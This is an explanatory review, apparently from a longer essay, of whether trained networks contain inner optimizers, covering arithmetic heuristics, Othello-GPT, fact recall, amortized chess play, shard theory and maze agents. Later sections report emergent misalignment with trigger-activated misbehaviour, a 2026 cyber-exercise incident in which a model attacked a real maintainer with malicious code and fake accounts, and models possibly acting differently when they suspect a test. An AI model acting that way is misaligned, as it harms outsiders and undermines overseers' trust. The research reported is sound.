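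Coherent preferences like these can come from simple reactions to features as well as from an inner objective. Suppose a network's pull toward an object starts at 0, rises by 2 if the object is a cross, and rises by 1 if it is red. A red cross scores 3, a blue cross 2 and a red ring 1. By the formula, the agent picks the blue cross over the red ring 73% of the time and the red cross over the red ring 88% of the time. These choices fit a consistent ranking, although the agent never compares plans.

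The agents also continued to value features of their first target after the second stage, even when the new target lacked them. Shape usually mattered more than color, unlike in the yellow gem experiment. Brown and Young could predict much of this with a model with only a few variables, but it describes the agents' preferences, not the computation inside the networks.

### Adding numbers with a bag of heuristics

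The best evidence that a network can get its competence from many small rules comes from language models doing arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

To find the components that matter, they first ran the model on one prompt, replaced one component's activity with its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. The important components together accounted for 96% of the full model's performance on their measure. In the middle and later layers, where the model forms the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough.

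Many of these neurons responded to patterns that a person could recognize. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range, which helped the model correctly compute 226 − 68 = 158. Other neurons responded to features of a single number, such as whether the first number was even.

Nikankin and colleagues listed such patterns by inspecting neurons. An algorithm then compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that fitted each pattern, and assigned the neuron to every pattern for which the overlap was above 0.6. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons (200 in each of 16 layers) for each of the four operators.

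Rough rules can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose one rule favors the 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180. A second favors even numbers, which leaves 16. A third favors numbers with a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. A fourth favors numbers below 165, which leaves only 158. In the model, each rule adds a little to the scores of the answers it favors rather than eliminating the others in turn. The model then gives the answer with the highest total.

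Two experiments tested whether the neurons cause the right answers. In one, the researchers switched off all the neurons of a given type. Accuracy on prompts that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and fell less on other prompts. Accuracy did not drop to zero because each answer relies on several kinds of rules, and some neurons miss prompts they should respond to.

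In the other experiment, they used each prompt's numbers and correct answer to work out which types of neuron should help with it, then switched off neurons of those types. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from unrelated types. They repeated this at different stages during the training of another model, Pythia-6.9B. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the rules do not seem to have replaced an earlier method.

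The prompts that the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, but together those neurons pushed less strongly toward the right answer.

Later work has questioned whether the rules are as separate as the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes that some of them may be fragments of circuits that handle one digit at a time. A neuron that responds to results with a particular remainder when divided by 5 might be tracking the last digit, and one that responds to results from 200 to 290 might be tracking a higher digit. This is still a hypothesis, because the evidence comes from a small exploratory analysis of individual neurons. Nikankin and colleagues had already warned that people chose the categories of rules, and that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

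*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether a model uses the same heuristic neurons for arithmetic written in symbols, words and code. It also summarizes earlier findings that removing arithmetic neurons badly damages a model's arithmetic but leaves many of its other abilities comparatively intact.

### The rules inside Othello-GPT

Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, on sequences of random legal moves in the board game Othello to predict which moves are legal next. Probes can read the board state from its activations, and changing those activations changes the moves it predicts. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, looks at how the network computes the board state and the legal moves.

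The researchers found rules that apply to small parts of the board. Under one rule, when a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network leans toward marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct the error.

Other neurons detect arrangements that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and the researchers found 610 neurons that detect groups of them very accurately. Neurons in three of the layers covered 75.2% of the arrangements at the strictest standard of accuracy, and 90.6% when the researchers used a looser standard and included more neurons. Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the associated move by an average of only 1.5%. Switching one off in the last layer raised the probability by 15%, which suggests that neurons there reduce the probability of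 moves that earlier layers have made too likely.

The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm. Their best guess was that it has only independent rules, which could explain why it still ranks an illegal move first about 0.01% of the time. A commenter pointed out that the obvious way to work out the board takes up to 60 sequential steps, while the network has only eight layers. Rules that run in parallel may therefore be close to the best it can do, as Vendrov's argument about limited computation would suggest.

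Another commenter doubted that researchers could tell a bag of rules from an algorithm by looking at individual neurons. In a circuit that adds numbers in parallel, each part performs only a simple logical operation, and no part looks like an addition algorithm. If a short description could generate all of Othello-GPT's rules, the rules might together amount to one algorithm. But this would not make the network an inner optimizer, because adding numbers and checking whether a move is legal do not require comparing plans.

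### The gap between the two kinds of evidence

The arithmetic and Othello studies identify rules and show that they affect the output, but neither network pursues a goal in the world. A language model that completes "226 − 68 =" has no obstacles to overcome in reaching 158, and Othello-GPT learned from random games and does not try to win. The CoinRun agent does steer toward an outcome, but Langosco and colleagues did not find the rules or search that produce this behavior. A direct demonstration would have to find, in the same network, both an unintended goal that the agent pursues competently in new situations and a set of rules that produces the pursuit without search.

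Research on maze agents has come closer. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, examines an agent that had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. In a test maze without locks, the agent could go straight to the gem, but it still took the blue key first about 93% of the time. This looks like the key collecting that Barnett predicted.

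The study traced part of the mechanism. In some of the network's channels, strongly negative activity marked the regions that the agent still had to visit, and this activity faded as the agent collected each item. When the researcher set the activity in some regions to zero, the agent avoided them and went to a region where the activity had not been zeroed, although no wall blocked its way to the others. Adding the same number to all the activations in one layer made the agent go to the green key first in up to 94% of trials.

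These interventions show that an internal map influences where the agent goes, but not how the network turns the map into a route, which might involve rules or some form of search. Most of the results come from one checkpoint of one small network. The larger shifts in activation pushed the network into states that do not occur in normal play, although setting activity to zero kept it within the normal range.

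*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a search for explicit goals in a more versatile agent. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights that had learned to play Craftax, a game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft. To do well, it had to gather resources, make tools and fight monsters, and it often had to complete one task before another became possible.

The researcher trained probes to predict what the agent would achieve, collect or make next. The probes were accurate, but no more accurate than probes trained only on the game. Using them to change the agent's activations did not give it new goals. This suggests that the agent did not represent those goals in a simple form, though it could have represented other goals, or the same ones in a form the probes could not detect.

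Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights made the original do as well at the new task as the retrained copy. When the researcher transferred weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

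The researcher interprets the agent as having "goal-conditioned reflexes", which respond to particular situations and can be strengthened by training, but no long-range planning that could serve any goal. If so, the agent is a good example of a collection of rules producing competent behavior. But the result is inconclusive, because the transferred weights might also belong to a part of the network that evaluates actions. The experiment also gave the agent new goals deliberately, so it does not show that the reflexes would competently pursue an unintended goal.

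## Can stored answers do the work of search?

A rule like "move right whenever possible" covers many situations at once. A network could instead store a separate answer for each situation it has met in a lookup-like circuit, a part of the network that maps recognized inputs to stored outputs with little computation in between. If stored answers can steer a system competently toward the wrong outcome, step 3 fails again, because the system would pursue a goal without comparing options when it acts.

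### How a network stores a fact

A language model can complete a sentence saying that Michael Jordan played basketball. It receives the name as two tokens, and neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" settles the sport alone. A single neuron could recognize the pair in the same way that a perceptron computes a logical AND:

ReLU(m + j − 1),

where m is 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, j is 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The result is 1 only for the full name, and the neuron's outgoing weights can then raise the score of "basketball".

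The network needs the nonlinear step. Suppose it just added separate basketball scores for the first name and surname, and the totals for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan were both 1. The totals for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" would then also average 1, so at least one of them would score 1 or more and look like a basketball player.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind tried to reverse-engineer how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. They studied 1,500 athletes and narrowed the recall down to five layers with about 50,000 neurons. On a filtered set of names, these layers gave the right sport 86% of the time.

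Blocking the connections between the five layers damaged recall, which suggests that later layers build on what earlier ones compute. The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan also tended not to matter for the eight other facts that the team tested. Both results are evidence against the simplest hypothesis, which was that each neuron responds to certain full names and outputs all the model's stored facts about those people in one step.

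Another hypothesis was that the early layers scramble each name into a code unlike any other name's, and the later layers look up that code. If the early layers only scrambled names, a probe on those layers could not predict the sport better than chance. But the probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The team rejected the strong form of the hypothesis but thought a weaker form might be partly true.

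They did find one neuron that was usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Replacing its activity with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

The team judged that it had "mostly failed" at the ambitious version of its goal. One reason may be that there is little structure to find. Knowing one athlete's sport hardly helps predict another's, so the network doesn't need meaningful intermediate steps. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, took the opposite approach and built layers that store chosen facts without retraining. They still describe the mechanism in trained models as unclear. A network can therefore work as a lookup table, and trained models recall facts much as if they contained one, but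 nobody has worked out how they store the entries.

Like the calculator's objective, the label "lookup table" is too easy to apply. The Google DeepMind team points out that anyone can describe any neuron with a finite set of inputs as a table by listing its output for each one. This includes a neuron that detects vertical edges in pictures. The label is informative only when there is no shorter description, such as "detects vertical edges".

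A network can do many tasks by combining memorization with rules of thumb. For example, it can form English plurals by adding "s" to most nouns and storing exceptions such as "children".

### Small tables that combine

A full table for adding two numbers from 0 to 999 has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 entries. A table for the last digit of the sum has 10 × 10 = 100, because the other digits do not affect it. The tens and hundreds columns each need 200 entries, since they also depend on whether the previous column carried a 1. Together, the three small tables have 500 entries and give the same sums as the full table. For numbers of up to six digits, the small tables would need 1,100 entries in total, compared with a trillion for the full table.

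Anthropic researchers found a different combination of small tables in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method. It replaces parts of a model with an approximation that is easier to interpret, and traces how the approximation's features, or patterns of activity, affect one another on a particular prompt.

When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths in parallel. One path estimates the size of the answer and activates a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. A lookup feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

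The same lookup feature helps with text that contains no explicit sum. In one example, the model had to complete the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count up from 1959. The right year was 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This causal intervention is good evidence that the model uses the feature as a small table that works in different contexts. (Asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the 1, which is not what the researchers saw.)

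Other models may rely less on tables. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports a similar split between estimating the size of the answer and finding remainders, such as whether it is odd or even. But Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them by manipulating it. That would be closer to how the network that learned remainders after division by 113 used angles to calculate.

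### Learning the answers that a search found

An addition table does not steer anything. To get goal-directed behavior from stored answers, the answers themselves have to serve a goal, and a search can supply them. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a forum post, Beren Millidge distinguishes between two ways of using optimization. A direct optimizer works out the best action afresh in each situation s:

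a*(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a. An amortized optimizer learns from a set of situations and their solutions. Training looks for the weights

θ* = argmin E[ℓ(f(s; θ), a*(s))],

where ℓ is the penalty for differing from the solution. After that, the network outputs f(s; θ*) directly.

The name refers to spreading the initial computation over many uses. Suppose a search takes 10 seconds per problem and a trained network takes a hundredth of a second. Solving a million problems by search to create the training data takes 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. Leaving aside training time, the network saves that much time after answering about a million more problems.

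Through amortization, a network can acquire a goal from a search that is no longer running. Suppose a route planner set to reach red ground guides Barnett's lander through thousands of landings, and a network learns to imitate it. After deployment, the network might fly the lander to the red crater without comparing any routes. The planner that produced the training data is an optimizer, and it explains why the network goes there. The network need not contain another optimizer, and it is a loss minimizer only in the weak sense.

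Millidge expects the two kinds of optimizer to differ in safety. With enough computing time, a direct optimizer can find solutions unlike any it has found before. An amortized optimizer depends on how well its network generalizes, and more computing power mainly helps it match the pattern of solutions in its data. If those solutions are safe, the main risk is that it generalizes badly. This reasoning is not reassuring if the search that produced the data had the wrong goal, because a better imitation would then reproduce that goal more faithfully.

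Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, uses learned networks to suggest promising moves to its search.

Training a network to imitate solutions might also produce a search inside it, if searching is the best way to reproduce them accurately. Like Vendrov, Millidge thinks the fixed number of steps in current networks makes this difficult, but is unsure. A commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs.

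### Chess without external search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a large-scale test of amortization in chess, reported in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that relies on search, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimates.

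The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the chess site Lichess. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, or 0.64 with a lead of 100 points.

The network got a little help from search. In overwhelmingly winning positions it sometimes kept switching between plans, so Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the network's top moves. Otherwise, the network only scores each legal move, and a short program picks the one with the highest score. Together they compare options by an explicit criterion, although they look only one move ahead.

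Other networks can name a move in a single pass, without even that comparison. The network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, can choose a move either way. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a newer network, Leela-CF, on games that Leela had played using search. They put Leela-CF's ratings on the same scale as the earlier tournament's by fixing the Stockfish imitator at 2299, its rating in that tournament.

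| System | Names a move in one pass | Scores each legal move | Uses a longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela-CF | 2374 | 2466 | Not in this comparison |
| Stockfish imitator | Not in this comparison | 2299 | Not applicable |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | Not applicable | Not applicable | 2711 |

A longer search adds more than 400 rating points to both AlphaZero and Leela, so their networks' stored answers do not fully replace search. But a network that outputs a move in a single forward pass can still play very well.

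The network cannot solve chess puzzles by storing whole positions. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles Ruoss and colleagues tested it on, but only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. The training data are also too large to store entry by entry. They contain about 57 estimates for each of the network's weights, and each estimate takes 7 bits to record because it falls into one of 128 ranges. Storing the estimates separately would take about 400 bits per weight, but a weight usually has 32 bits or fewer.

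This rules out a simple lookup table, but the network could still store answers for parts of positions and combine them, as Claude does with digits. It could also be searching internally.

### Why strength does not reveal the method

The Stockfish imitator was rated 2895 against humans but 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that bots may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that humans tend to resign lost games where a bot would play on. The two groups' ratings may also not be comparable.

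A network can get better at puzzles without playing better. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), one training method raised a network's puzzle accuracy by about one percentage point, to 94.9%, but did not improve its play.

Even a perfect measure of strength would not show how a network chooses its moves. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a smaller network while keeping the number of weights the same. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen, then fell slightly with thirty-two. Extra layers would help both a network that searches step by step and one that combines simple patterns into more complicated ones.

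*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found look-ahead in one of Leela's networks by studying its internal activity. That network and the Stockfish imitator seem about equally good at tactical puzzles, but that does not show that they work the same way.

### Where the answers run out

Unfamiliar positions are more informative. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to predict Stockfish's best move directly. They removed from the training data positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens, and then tested the network on such positions.

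The network chose Stockfish's top move 70.5% of the time on ordinary puzzles and 67.7% of the time on puzzles of a kind the researchers had removed from its training data, so its competence extended beyond the positions in that data. The researchers then made extreme boards with up to 15 white knights. The network's moves were still legal 90.2% of the time but matched Stockfish's top choice only 2% of the time. Its knowledge of how pieces move carried over much better than its knowledge of which moves are good.

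Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. The goal is the same in both games and the pieces move the same way, so a program that finds its moves by search should adapt fairly easily. The gap between the two games was much smaller on Lichess, where the network was rated 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. They suggest that this is because human opponents also rely on familiar patterns.

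The network came last in a variant called Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde because its search does not include Black's new goal, so the researchers used a version that supports the variant. The network's only input was the board, which gave it no information that the goal had changed. An inner search for checkmate would also have lacked the new goal, so the network's difficulties as Black are weak evidence against such a search.

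Its results as White are more informative, because White still had to checkmate the black king. It won only 31 of 250 games as White, compared with 76 of 250 as Black. This looks more like learned patterns failing on an unfamiliar board than like a search pursuing the wrong goal. An inner search is still possible, since a search that relied on learned judgments of positions could also fail on an unfamiliar board.

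We can predict such a network's play well in ordinary positions by assuming that it has the goal of winning. If Stockfish had searched for ways to lose, the same training would presumably have produced a network that loses skillfully, so the goal comes from the search that labeled the data. Whether the network itself has the goal depends on what counts as having one. It does, over a limited range of positions, if goals are patterns of behavior, but if having a goal requires comparing plans, we cannot tell from the network's results.

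*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, by Vendrov, suggests that a network trained to imitate a search might go wrong in similar ways. This seems most likely where the network imitates the search well. Such a network is limited by how far its patterns generalize rather than by how many situations it can list. A full table has to grow with every new situation, as the maze table did, but a last-digit table works for numbers of any length. A lander that had learned from the misdirected planner might therefore get around a new ridge on its way to the crater if the ridge resembled those in its training, but crash into one that required a different kind of detour.

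## Can a network's goal change with its context?

A lander that imitates a misdirected planner heads for red ground in every situation its training prepared it for. Other networks may instead have a context-dependent policy, meaning that their apparent goal changes with the situation or the prompt. This is a problem for step 2 of the argument, which takes a competent departure from low loss as evidence that the network has another goal of its own. A network with a context-dependent policy may have no single goal.

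### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). They argue that reward strengthens computations that ran in particular situations, so similar situations will tend to activate those computations again. They call the resulting tendencies shards. For example, a baby who happens to grab a pouch and taste juice becomes more likely to reach for juice when it is in sight. At first this is little more than a reflex, but once the child has learned a model of its surroundings, the tendency can favor plans that end in juice.

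Shards therefore differ from the rules in Barnett's lander, which apply one at a time. A shard may itself plan, and several shards may be active at once and favor different actions. A simple version of this competition gives each action a score:

score(a, x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · vᵢ(a),

where wᵢ(x) is how strongly situation x activates tendency i, and vᵢ(a) is how much that tendency favors action a.

Suppose an agent in a maze can go left toward some cheese or right toward a corner. The pull toward the corner is always 2, while the pull toward the cheese is 3 when the cheese is near and 1 when it is far. If the probability of going left is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the pull toward the cheese minus the pull toward the corner, the agent goes left 73% of the time when the cheese is near and 27% of the time when it is far. If an experimenter erases the cheese from the agent's internal activity, the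 pull toward it drops to 0, but the agent still has a direction because the pull toward the corner remains, and it goes there 88% of the time.

Whether this counts against step 3 depends on what the scores rate. If they rate the next move, adding them up is not a search, just as an image classifier does not search when it picks a label. But if the network generates several complete plans, adds up the support for each and carries out the plan with the most, it is searching by a criterion and could qualify as an inner optimizer under the 2019 definition. In that case, shard theory rules out only a criterion that is the same in every situation.

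Separate tendencies might not survive long training. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Turner that policies from reinforcement learning probably do not purely optimize anything. But he thought once a system understands the world well, choosing actions for the reward they will bring tends to work better than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent would come to favor it. Turner has since become less attached to predicting which shards will form, because he expects the most important AIs to be language models with tools attached, not networks that are themselves agents.

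### A maze agent with two targets

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues looked for context-dependent goals inside a network. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking agents, which was trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went past it to the top-right corner.

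In each maze, the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner at the square where the routes to them split. It was more likely to choose the cheese if the cheese was close to that square. Straight-line distance affected this choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. It should not matter to an agent that weighs the value of the cheese against the length of the walk, since the agent cannot go through walls. This is some evidence that the cheese attracts the agent partly because it looks close.

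In a layer about halfway through the network, the researchers found eleven channels (grids of activations that correspond to places in the maze) that were active at the location of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in a different maze. The agent's behavior changed little if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, but if it was in a different place in the second maze, the agent tended to act as if the cheese had moved there.

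The researchers could also redirect the agent by editing the network's activations. Raising a single activation at a chosen position often drew the agent there, though this worked better for some squares than others and was less reliable than moving the real cheese. Subtracting the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese made the agent largely ignore the cheese and head for the corner, as the competition model predicts.

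These results show that one of the agent's targets has its own representation, shared by several channels, which influences the agent's route. They do not show how the network turns a marked location into a path. The network might react to the mark one step at a time or work backward from it. The same uncertainty remains for the key-collecting agent, whose internal map a later study altered in a similar way.

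Later in 2023, Turner and other researchers applied the method to much larger networks. They changed the topic and tone of a language model's text by adding the difference between two sets of activations as the model ran.

### One network, many characters

A language model can write both sides of a negotiation over a used car. In the buyer's lines it argues for a low price, and in the seller's lines for a high one. The weights are the same throughout, so no single preference about the price explains the text. We can write the earlier picture of a predictor and its masks as a mixture:

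P(text | context) = Σ_c P(c | context) · P(text | c, context),

where c ranges over the characters that could be speaking. Training can change what a character is like, or it can change how likely each character is.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report a case in which narrow training seems to have brought out a different character. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help and the answer was code with an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers that said AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or recommended illegal acts. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original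 model. The rate was about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

Their control experiments help explain it. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The most informative control used the same insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it, for instance to teach a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the intent the assistant appears to have, and not just on the code it writes.

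The mixture model shows why the request could matter so much. Suppose the odds that the assistant is a malicious character start at 1 to 999. A malicious character slips a flaw into its code 80% of the time, and a helpful one does so by accident 2% of the time. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.02 = 40. After two such answers the odds are 1,600 to 999, which is about a 62% chance that the character is malicious. If the user had asked for the flaw, both characters would write it and the odds would not change. Gradient descent does not perform this calculation, but it may have a similar effect if changing the character is an easy way to make all the flawed answers more likely.

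The new behavior still depends on context. Asking the fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer in Python code or the JSON data format made misaligned answers more common. In another experiment, the training data were number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil, and they often included numbers such as 666 and 911. Misalignment was strongest when the questions had the same structure as the training prompts. The researchers also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word.

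The effect does not require assistant training, since Betley and colleagues also found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B before any such training. This evidence is harder to interpret, though. After fine-tuning, the model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to embed their questions in a small web application, where a malicious message in the code could count as either insecure code or a misaligned answer.

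Emergent misalignment is not a clear example of a network pursuing a wrong goal. Betley and colleagues distinguish it from goal misgeneralization because the behavior is diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model can praise a dictator in one answer and recommend a dangerous drug in another without the two answers serving a common purpose. The training data covered only requests for code, so it left open how the model would answer other questions. The model answered them in what looks like the manner of a villain, which it could do without having a villain's goals.

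Researchers have also found internal features that track such characters. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found the "toxic persona" feature described earlier by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after this kind of fine-tuning. In ordinary text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the model had apparently learned it before fine-tuning made it prominent. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's behavior. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Anthropic researchers found directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy by comparing a model's activity when instructions encouraged a trait with its activity when they discouraged it. Shifts along these directions during fine-tuning correlated with changes in how strongly the model showed the traits.

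The interventions are good evidence that the features affect which character the model enacts. They do not show that the character's goals are located in a single place in the network, or that a search uses those goals.

### An attack that the model called harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a flag, a protected piece of data, from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and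 created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Its reasoning described the people it was attacking as "personas". AISI's summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack without internet access. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's record of its work with a summary to keep the record short enough for the model to read. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating realistic results of its actions,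 or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack, or at least prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked under conditions where they answered that attacking would cause real harm. But when the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

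A context-dependent policy would explain this. A long hacking task would activate tendencies to keep going and find a way in, while a direct question would activate tendencies strengthened by training on questions about ethics and safety. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalized less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not test this without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

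But the gap between the model's answers and its actions doesn't require two goals. An agent that cared only about getting the flag could know that its plan would harm someone and say so when asked, just as a burglar can know that burglary is harmful. The gap could also come from a collection of habits, such as following the most promising lead and treating anything that helps with the task as part of the exercise.

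The model's written reasoning is also some evidence. Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding that the maintainer was simulated, and many of its reasons were plainly bad. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, and every one they observed favored the conclusion that allowed the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive is probably to complete the task. Anthropic found a similar bias when it examined earlier incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation while a configuration error connected it to the open internet.

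In some runs the reasoning also looks like a search. In a related set of simulated challenges, Mythos 5 considered an email account, a GitHub account and other ways in, and ruled out each one when it failed. So the model does compare some plans, at least in writing. However, the goal of finding the flag came from its instructions, and the unintended part was its disregard for the limits on how to find it. That disregard could come from the criterion the model uses to compare plans, from a habit of classifying people as part of the exercise before it compares any plans, or from a tendency to respect limits that becomes too weak during long tasks.

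Looking inside the network has not yet settled the question. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. A planner indifferent to the transgression could have this awareness, and so could a network whose aversion to transgressing was outweighed by a stronger tendency. Experiments on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, also changed the activations. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on that model's system card, adding a direction for a cautious or perfectionist character made the model deliberate more and act less destructively, while directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed had the opposite effect. Recklessness in that model therefore varied with something like mood and character, but a planner with a fixed objective might also notice more problems with a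 plan if it deliberated longer.

Better results in later tests are equally hard to interpret. Across 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer models were also much more likely to recognize that the challenge was an alignment test, which Mythos 5 raised as a possibility in only 2% of runs. They might avoid attacking outsiders in general, or only when they suspect a test, and both policies produce the same behavior whenever the model recognizes the test.

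### Clean and messy goal-directedness

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs might fake good behavior to gain power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a system can be goal-directed. In the clean version, the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, such as a model of the world and an ability to reason about means and ends, so training could change the goal without changing the machinery. In the messy version, goal-directed behavior comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate, and it is hard to separate the system's goals from its beliefs and skills. Carlsmith links this picture of human behavior to shard theory.

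He expects training to push systems both toward explicit reasoning about how to reach a goal and toward local heuristics. Explicit reasoning helps a system that has to cope with many environments, while heuristics may work better for one that has to act quickly in a narrow range of situations. For example, a bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, even though the same instincts would fail in the cryptocurrency market. Humans seem to fall somewhere in between. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also take a cookie from the jar without deciding to.

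When goals and skills are mixed, replacing a goal can affect performance. Carlsmith compares two equally able workers on a factory farm. One is indifferent to the animals and enjoys doing the job efficiently. The other is an animal-rights advocate who took the job to earn money for animal charities, and is likely to do it worse because horror and pity interfere. Similarly, if an AI's skills are tied to its values, one that only pretends to share its developers' aims may perform worse than one that has those aims.

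Messy goal-directedness is a likely way for the dichotomy to fail. A messy system can pursue an unintended outcome competently, sometimes by planning, without using a single objective to guide everything it does. Carlsmith stresses that messiness does not make a system safe, since humans are messy too. He also says he is not fully clear on the distinction between clean and messy goal-directedness. Even the cleanest planner is made of small computations that do not look goal-directed on their own, so finding many such computations in a network doesn't show that it is messy.

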